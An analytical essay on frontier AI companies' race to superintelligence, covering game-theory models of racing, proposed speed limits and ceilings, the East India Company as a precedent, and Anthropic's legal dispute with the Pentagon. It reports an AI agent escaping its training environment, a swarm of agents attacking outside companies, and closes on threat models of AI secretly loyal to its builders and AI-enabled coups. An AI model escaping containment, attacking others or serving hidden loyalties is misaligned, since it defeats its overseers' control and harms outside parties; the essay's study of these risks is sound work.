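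Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification between states. They treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, so inspection could be enough to stop it. But this depends on a superintelligence project being easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Neither condition holds between companies, because the model that might lead to superintelligence is closely related to the one their customers use to write software.

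#### Stopping alone

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was training. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

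OpenAI lost little by pausing for eleven days. If its research was running at about twice its old speed, as Anthropic's was, the company gave up roughly three weeks of progress at the old pace, and it could keep selling its existing models. The pause also clearly served OpenAI's own interests, since even a company that wanted to rule the world would want to prevent accidents in its laboratory. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI takes accidents seriously, but it is very weak evidence of what the company would do if it won. It also shows that a leading company can pause briefly while its rivals continue, which the July signatories had made sound impossible.

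During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, an argument from evidence like those used in aviation, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". A rival could learn from the guidelines what OpenAI thinks it should do, but would have to take OpenAI's word on whether it follows them.

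#### Speed limits and ceilings

In November, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed rules for all AI companies. Amodei wanted legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the whole frontier. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. An inspector enforcing this wait would have to know what every internal model was doing at all times, since a company could let a new model help with research and say that people had done the work. Amodei still opposed a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

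OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, proposes that companies agree on a limit to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same.

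They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a company could submit a weaker model than its best. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ a lot in what they can do, because later training and better tools add abilities that the score doesn't measure.

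Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as it stands, the proposal is too vague to violate, so a company can't show good faith by complying with it.

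### Fear of the race, or a comfortable lead

The companies may be asking for limits because they fear the race or because they want to keep a favourable position in it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya took the second view of Amodei's September essay, saying it would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Amodei did write that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic was ahead in sales at the time.

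Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, and so did Musk. By 15 September OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Their agreement counts against the idea that Amodei only wanted to lock in Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, since his rivals should have objected to that. It counts less against the idea that the established companies wanted protection from newcomers, Chinese developers and free downloadable models, since they would all benefit from it. Agreeing was also easy in a week when the public was alarmed about AI.

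The November proposals suit the companies that made them. Anthropic, which has the larger sales, proposed that companies wait 90 days before each new generation of models. Under that rule, a company three months ahead of another would keep its lead. OpenAI, which has fallen behind, proposed that companies stop at a fixed ceiling for six months. The follower would then reach the ceiling halfway through the pause, and the lead would disappear.

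This isn't proof of bad faith. People who sincerely fear a race will still prefer the remedy that restricts them least, and Amodei's waits would require Anthropic to give up something important. A leader could otherwise use its AI to turn a short lead into a long one, but a wait before every generation would keep it about one generation ahead however fast its AI worked. A company that wanted a decisive advantage, and thought it was in front, would be giving up its best chance of getting one. It would offer to accept the waits only if it was afraid of something or expected the law never to pass.

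Most of the fears the leaders voice, though, are about something other than domination by each other. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down in September were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Either fear could give him a denial motive towards a careless rival, but he blamed the race to the bottom on "commercial incentives". In its November post, OpenAI praises commercial competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. The leaders sound much more like rival statesmen when they discuss China. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Two months earlier, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said something similar, that if the Chinese pulled ahead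 on AI, "then nothing else matters".

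## What models of the race predict when losing is feared

Fear that a rival will win could make a company race harder even if nobody there wants power. Simple contest models show how much harder, and why outsiders learn so little about a company's motives from watching it race.

### A contest between two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies are racing to build AGI. Winning is worth *V* to each of them, and a rival's win costs it *L*. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a company that spends $30 billion against a rival's $10 billion has a 75% chance of winning. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a rule of this kind in its leading example and traces it to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work.

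If the company spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, then:

- expected result = *V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *L* × *y*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

This equals (*V* + *L*) × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *L* − *x*. The subtracted *L* stays the same however much the company spends, so the company's effort depends only on *V* + *L*, the gap between winning and losing.

When the two companies spend equal amounts, an extra dollar raises a company's chance of winning by 1/(4*x*), which is worth (*V* + *L*)/(4*x*). Each company keeps spending until an extra dollar brings in only a dollar, which happens when *x* = (*V* + *L*)/4. Substituting this into the formula gives each company an expected payoff of (*V* − 3*L*)/4.

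| *V* | *L* | Each spends | Each expects | One that stays out gets | Each expects if they toss a coin instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | −50 | −100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

With a prize of 100 and no feared loss, each company spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. If each company also fears a loss of 100 should its rival win, it spends 50 and expects a net loss of 50. Racing is still rational, because a company that stays out lets its rival win and loses 100. But both would be better off without the race, since each would expect 0 if they tossed a coin for AGI or if nobody built it. Each company expects to lose by racing whenever the feared loss *L* is more than a third of the prize *V*.

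Fear of losing makes a truce more valuable but also harder to keep. Suppose the companies agree to spend only 1 each. If *L* is 0, a company that breaks the agreement does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and leaves it 32 better off. If *L* is 100, it does best by spending about 13, and it gains about 74. A company that cuts its spending alone gets little restraint in return. If *L* is 100 and one company halves its spending from 50 to 25, its rival's best reply is to cut from 50 to only about 46.

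Investors set a limit to all this, because they compare investing with keeping their money, not with living under the rival. When *V* and *L* are both 100, an investor pays 50 for an even chance of 100 and breaks even. If *L* rose to 200, each company would want to spend 75 for the same even chance, and its investors would expect to lose 25. A company can therefore act on a fear greater than the prize itself only if its investors share the fear or overestimate the prize, or if its founder can pay. (Musk can pay for more than most.)

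### What the feared loss consists of

The last row of the table shows why it is hard to infer a company's motives from its spending. A company that does not fear losing and expects a prize of 200 spends 50, the same as one that fears losing and expects a prize of 100. Deciding the winner by coin toss would also improve both companies' prospects by the same amount, so both have equal reason to want a truce that leaves the prize to be won.

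The frightened company would accept a truce in which nobody ever builds AGI, because a payoff of 0 is better than −50, while the greedy company would refuse because it would give up an expected gain of 50. Altman and Brockman express the frightened company's preference when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, though they say they fear the AI rather than losing the race.

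Even a reliable measure of *L* wouldn't distinguish power from profit, because a company protecting an existing business also has something to lose. If a rival's AGI would destroy search advertising worth 100 to Google, Google's *L* would be 100 even if its leaders didn't care who controls AGI. A new company with no business to protect could have the same *L* because it wants to keep a rival from control (a denial motive), and the two would race equally hard. *V* can also combine profit and power, so the model can be used to separate the two motives only if we already know what *V* and *L* consist of.

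For this reason, Musk's fear of DeepMind in 2016, before OpenAI had any sales to lose, is more informative than the companies' recent conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have tens of billions of dollars in annual sales to protect, so their fear of losing could be just an ordinary commercial fear.

### Trading safety for speed

Companies can also race by taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

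A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If this value exceeds 1, every team is fully safe.

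With two teams, a *μ* of 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1, and no races end in disaster. At full enmity, going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. A higher *μ* makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Knowledge makes matters worse. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn how capable they are, whether each learns only its own capability or everybody's. When everything is public, the leader takes as much risk as it must to stay ahead of the second team, and a close second pushes it to take a lot. (More teams are not always worse. If each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes it likelier that the winner is good enough not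 to need the risk.)

Whether putting outside evaluators inside AI companies reduces the danger depends on what the evaluators disclose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing a technology, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both always stop by a definite point, provided the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further. If they find out only after a long enough delay, they may race until the disaster happens. An evaluator therefore helps by telling a company that its rival has paused, but may do harm by revealing that the rival is only a month behind. That possible harm makes Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment a little easier to justify.

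*e* measures the gap between winning and losing, as *V* + *L* does, and has little to do with hostility, so its name, "enmity", is misleading. A company whose leaders cared only about its survival, and expected to go bankrupt if they lost, would have an enmity of 1 even towards a rival they liked. A pledge to share the winnings lowers *e* without making anyone friendlier. Bova and colleagues added such a pledge to the model and found that companies gained most from joining it when the race was most dangerous.

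Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmities above 1, so the model excludes leaders who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also give every team the same enmity and let the teams choose only once. The assumption that safety always slows a team down is more doubtful for companies. OpenAI lost eleven days of training after an agent escaped, and better containment might have prevented that loss.

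### Racing at a loss without fearing the rival

A company can rationally race at an expected loss even if it doesn't care which company wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but they all keep racing. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that the others are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

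Suppose that AGI built in a hurry has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company 100, and a 40% chance of earning the winner 100. Achieving it is worth 40 − 60 = −20, so a company with no rivals would leave it alone. But if a rival is certain to build it, staying out is worth −60. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 20 − 60 = −40, so the company joins. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the cost of racing.)

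Nobody in this example minds being ruled by anyone. An executive who seeks only profit could believe his own warnings of catastrophe and still build the thing he warns about, though people often conclude that such executives must be lying or must want power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method, and calls the conditions under which firms race at a loss the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe makes this region larger, although people usually hope that enough danger will make everyone careful. Well-designed liability can deter the firms from racing, because the company that causes the harm then has more to lose than the others.

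In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to work on safety as well as speed. A government that rationed chips could therefore increase the danger in a small industry. When the number of firms is above the critical number, more resources make AGI more dangerous. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, but nobody knows whether that is above or below the critical number, which depends on the size of the prize and the danger.

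*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race, in which three companies compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. A purely commercial contest could thus make companies go nearly four times as fast as would be best for them jointly. But Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the size of the prize, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose that speed. The result therefore shows only that profit could explain such a race.

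Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. In the model it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Restraint by one company works only slightly better, because its rivals slow down only partway. That is a weaker response than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope for when a firm credibly commits to caution.

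### A model of states, applied to companies

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose whether to accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still finishes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

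Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, minus *c*. If *c* is 10, accelerating alone yields 70, so both countries accelerate and expect 50 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so a country that trusts the other to be cautious will be cautious too, and the race is a coordination game like the stag hunt. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

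Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser also gains something, because AGI spreads. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage would disagree. If losing means subjection and *B* is −60, the left side of the inequality rises from 20 to 40, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma again even when *c* is 30. A belief in decisive advantage can therefore mean that stopping the race requires a penalty for cheating, when good evidence of restraint would otherwise have been enough.

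In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their answers don't show which game they are in, because players in either game prefer shared restraint to a shared race. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since enforcement matters most when the parties are tempted to cheat.

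The RAND model has governments guiding their firms, and Abraham and colleagues leave private firms as players to future work. Several things change if the players are companies. A company's shareholders can lose no more than their shares, however much harm it does to everyone else. A danger that a government counts as 30 might therefore count as 10 to the company, which is enough to turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. (This discount disappears if the catastrophe would also kill the shareholders.)

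Companies also earn money before AGI arrives. In a second version of the model, the countries play repeated rounds until AGI arrives and receive some income in each one. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, and the other numbers are the same as in the coordination game above. Mutual caution then lasts only if accelerating alone earns less than 2.5 extra per round, which is small compared with the prize of 100. A company that accelerates alone could earn more than that, because customers move quickly to the best model. Two companies could therefore fail to cooperate because of short-term sales, even if they agreed completely about the danger.

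Companies can change the game by merging or by holding each other's shares, which raises the value of coming second. A government can also fine a company that accelerates, and a fine can deter acceleration more than a higher *c* would. Once a rival has accelerated, a company bears *c* whatever it does, but it pays the fine only if it accelerates too. When *B* is 20, a fine of more than 20 makes caution the better choice regardless of what the rival does.

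### What happens when people play

The models assume that players calculate correctly, but people in experiments behave somewhat differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people matched in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

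The two researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. Players were considerably more likely to be unsafe if the opponent had just been unsafe. That fits the circle of fear in a security dilemma, but it also fits plain retaliation. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed.

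Intelligence Rising is a much richer but less controlled game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies and decide what AI research to fund, openly or in secret. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

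In the games, the company teams nearly always raced each other when research was public, and they tried to poach each other's researchers. They urged governments to take AI safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns, and no team did. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader.

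In these attacks, a government and its companies usually acted together against the other country's bloc. American companies tended to side with the US government, and the Chinese company often behaved almost as part of its own government. The fear that made these games dangerous was mostly between states, so the attacks are weaker evidence than they seem for premise 4, that the companies threaten one another much as rival states do.

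The games give premise 1 little support. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, so there was no single winner. Players also resisted scenarios in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future", even though most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder whether this resistance was good judgement or a failure of imagination.

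These games are weak evidence of what real companies would do. The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided what the players' actions achieved, and then wrote the paper with one other colleague. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account rests on memory, and it often gives no count more precise than "quite a few". The designers also built some of the results into the rules by giving teams set conditions for victory and arranging for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early. Players knew the game would end that day, and nobody lost a job or a fortune by releasing dangerous AI. Most importantly, there was no comparison group in which coming second was harmless, and players might have raced just as hard there because people like to win games.

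### How to measure the feared loss

In the two-company contest, *V* + *L* is four times what each company spends. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, mostly to computing capacity, which would put its *V* + *L* at about $3.6 trillion. That estimate is far too crude, because a company that wasn't racing would also want many of those computers to serve its customers. A better estimate would need accounts that separate the computing power a company uses to get ahead from what it uses to serve customers. It would also need a record of how much a month's lead has been worth in sales, which Gan had to infer from an assumed speed.

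The stock market could help isolate the commercial part. Anthropic's shares have traded since November, so investors now put a price on news about its rivals. Suppose a rival's breakthrough lowers Anthropic's chance of winning by two percentage points, raises the rival's by the same amount, and cuts Anthropic's market value by $40 billion. Investors then value the gap between winning and losing at $40 billion ÷ 0.02 = $2 trillion. Someone would have to estimate the two percentage points, perhaps from a betting market. The breakthrough might also convince investors that AI in general is worth more, which would offset part of the fall.

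If better accounts showed each of two equal rivals spending $750 billion purely to get ahead, their leaders would be acting as if the gap were $3 trillion. The extra trillion might be the value they put on control, or on denying it to the rival. It might also be optimism, since founders tend to value their products more highly than shareholders do. The trusted-rival test would help to tell these apart. If a company relaxed when someone it trusted took over the rival, that would suggest it had been worried about control, because it would still have the same sales to lose.

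The most direct evidence of what kind of loss a company fears would be the documents its directors read before approving a large purchase of computers. Such documents may become public one day, as some of OpenAI's private documents did through Musk's lawsuit. The feared loss is probably commercial if they contain only sales forecasts, and partly non-commercial if they discuss what a particular rival would do with AGI. However, a listed company's lawyers would probably advise against putting that discussion in writing.

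## Whether a company could act as a sovereign while a state stands over it

A company has less to fear from a rival's victory if someone could overrule the winner. Nobody can overrule a state that has disarmed its enemies, but if Anthropic built a superintelligence tomorrow, OpenAI could still sue it, lobby against it and call the police. Premise 4, that companies threaten one another much as rival states do, is therefore weakest on this point. It holds only if a company could escape the state's authority or take over the state, or if its rivals think it could.

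### Dominating a market, steering a government, replacing one

A sovereign holds final authority over a territory, has the force to uphold it and answers to no higher power. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a ruler can't share such authority with subjects, because "two infinities cannot exist". By that standard, a company that submits to a state's laws is not a sovereign, however rich it is.

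A company could seek to dominate a market, steer a government, or replace one, and people tend to confuse these ambitions. A company that dominates a market is still subject to the state. It can overcharge its customers, but it needs courts to make them pay, and the same courts can break it up, as they did Standard Oil in 1911. A company that seeks to steer a government has no soldiers of its own and wants the state to stay strong, since it hopes to use the state's power. A company that seeks to replace a government needs either its own force or control of the government's.

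A company has good reason to fear a rival that steers the state. If officials did whatever Anthropic advised, they could refuse permits for OpenAI's data centres and write safety rules that only Anthropic could meet, and the police would enforce these decisions. Two companies could then use the state that governs them both to threaten each other.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei warned about both political ambitions. He wrote that companies have sometimes become powerful enough to "capture the state or adopt quasi-state characteristics", and cited the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as examples. In the Gilded Age, railway companies steered governments by controlling many legislators. The East India Company steered one government and replaced several others.

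### How the East India Company became a sovereign

The East India Company was what Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call a company-state, a trading firm run for profit whose charter gave it the power to wage war, make peace and govern. They argue that company-states drove European expansion more than sovereign states did.

The English company gained its powers gradually. Its charter of 1600 let it make laws and punish offenders, as long as the laws didn't conflict with England's. In 1661 the Crown allowed it to raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. It received Bombay in 1669 and permission to mint money in 1677. In 1765, after the company had won a war in Bengal, another sovereign, the Mughal emperor, gave it the right to collect taxes there. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava,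 2022) reports that by 1800 the company ruled about a fifth of the world and had a larger army than England's.

Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's managers and shareholders from 1678 to 1795, and found that they at first treated these powers as a privilege that Crown and Parliament had delegated. After the conquest of Bengal, they claimed the powers as the company's own by right. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of fifty thousand men, and he didn't mention anyone having delegated these powers to them.

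The East India Company went to Asia to buy spices and cloth. It came to want to rule as it fought wars, negotiated peace and discovered how much money it could collect in taxes. A company's motives today, including an AI company's, are therefore a poor guide to its motives after it has gained a great deal of power.

Parliament took most of a century to recover what the company had claimed. It had an opportunity in the early 1770s, when the company needed a bailout of £1.5 million. Parliament attached conditions to the money and resolved in 1773 that the company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". The directors answered that they would rather go without the money, and the prime minister, Lord North, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal.

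Controlling the company's men in India was harder still. In 1782 Parliament told the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general. They agreed in August, then changed their minds in October because he had begun to win a war. An act of 1784 put six government commissioners over the company and forbade it to pursue conquest, but Hastings went on authorising his own wars. He returned to England in 1785 and later spent seven years on trial before the House of Lords, which acquitted him. The company gave up trade in 1833 and the government of India in 1858.

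The company's rise depended on conditions that a firm in San Francisco doesn't have. The Crown wanted it to hold sovereign powers because this was a cheap way to pursue trade and conquest far from home. The Mughal Empire, which might have stopped it, was collapsing. International law has changed too. A review published by the Independent Institute reports that Phillips and Sharman attribute the decline of company-states partly to a new legal order centred on states that excluded private arrangements between companies and local rulers.

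Distance also protected the company. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, so a war could be over before London had heard of it. An AI company is close to its government, but it might gain a similar protection from speed. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI research went twelve times as fast as it used to, legislators who took a two-month recess would return to find two years of progress at the old pace. (At double speed, which is closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic, they would find four months.)

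### Are technology companies sovereign already?

Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks that some technology companies have already taken over part of what states do. His *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* summarises his 2021 essay "The Technopolar Moment" as arguing that a handful of them can take control over societies, economies and even national security from governments. He wrote that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, a line that The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes in order to disagree. *The next great game*, published by Bremmer's own company GZERO Media, goes a little further and says that technology companies have "final authority" in the digital world, as governments do in the physical one.

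In one of the better examples, Ukraine asked Elon Musk in September 2022 to switch on his Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and so a private citizen decided what a state at war could do that night.

The word "final" is the problem with Bremmer's claim, because the digital world runs on computers that are located in some country, draw power from a grid that officials regulate, and contain chips that a government can ban from sale. Musk's social network X could decide who spoke on it in Brazil only as long as the courts allowed it. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked X, which had refused to take down certain accounts or name a legal representative. X gave in, paid its fines and returned in October.

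Frontier developers are more exposed to this sort of pressure than a social network is, because they need far more chips and electricity, and a data centre is hard to hide and impossible to move quickly. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* also rejects Bremmer's conclusion, and Bremmer himself allowed that he might be wrong. In one of the three futures he sketched in 2021, as GZERO Media recalled in 2025, states reassert control. His essay works better as a warning about what might happen than as a description of who is in charge now.

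### What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is the best test so far, because a frontier developer refused its own government something the government badly wanted. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that the law had not caught up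 with what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (a post formerly called Secretary of Defense), gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

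Amodei refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Anthropic sued under two different laws, and the outcomes differed. On 27 August the federal court in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising the government. The court set aside a designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

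On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble and held that they made no difference. It also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

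Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

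So far the dispute mostly supports Bremmer's critics. A president removed Anthropic's products from the government with a social media post, and the company turned to the courts. When it asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend the designation, it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges refused in April and called the potential loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

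But the government didn't get unrestricted use of Claude either, and it soon wanted Anthropic's next model. According to the California court, Amodei was discussing Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, with senior White House officials in April. News outlets reported at about that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Anthropic had some leverage because officials found its product hard to do without.

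### A veto or a condition of sale?

Anthropic's refusal looks much more like ordinary freedom of contract than the conduct of a sovereign. A sovereign imposes rules on people who never agreed to them. Anthropic proposed terms to a customer, the Pentagon, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it didn't like them. The company also couldn't enforce the terms itself. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Musk had more power over Ukraine's drones because he ran the network and could refuse service immediately.

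Some evidence supports Hegseth's charge of a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, stated in court papers that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders described a possible exception to their limits, which would have required the Pentagon to phone the company for permission in real time. If they did propose this, an executive might have had to approve a military action while it was under way. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

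The D.C. Circuit raised a harder problem. The military will want new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves in training. A company could train a model to refuse certain orders, and the refusal would take effect without any contract or telephone call. The Pentagon tests each version before using it and can reject it, so the government would still make the final decision, though rejecting a model is a real option only if there is another one to use.

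In February the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the government was breaking with Anthropic. But a condition of sale becomes something like a veto as the seller approaches a monopoly. If Anthropic's AI had been three years ahead of every other American company's, with a Chinese company close behind, the same two clauses would have decided what the American military could do, and Anthropic would have been steering the government whether it meant to or not.

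A government in that position would probably compel the company to supply it, as Hegseth threatened to do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, feared that the government already had too much such power. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, Anthropic's likely replacement must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

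### How AI could loosen the state's hold

The state has this power over companies because soldiers, police officers and officials carry out its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how advanced AI could change that. Even a dictator now depends on many people, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a small group might be able to seize a country without persuading anyone else.

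Forethought thinks the likeliest people to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. It identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them personally, whatever the law says.
- AI could be secretly loyal to whoever built it.
- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning and hacking.

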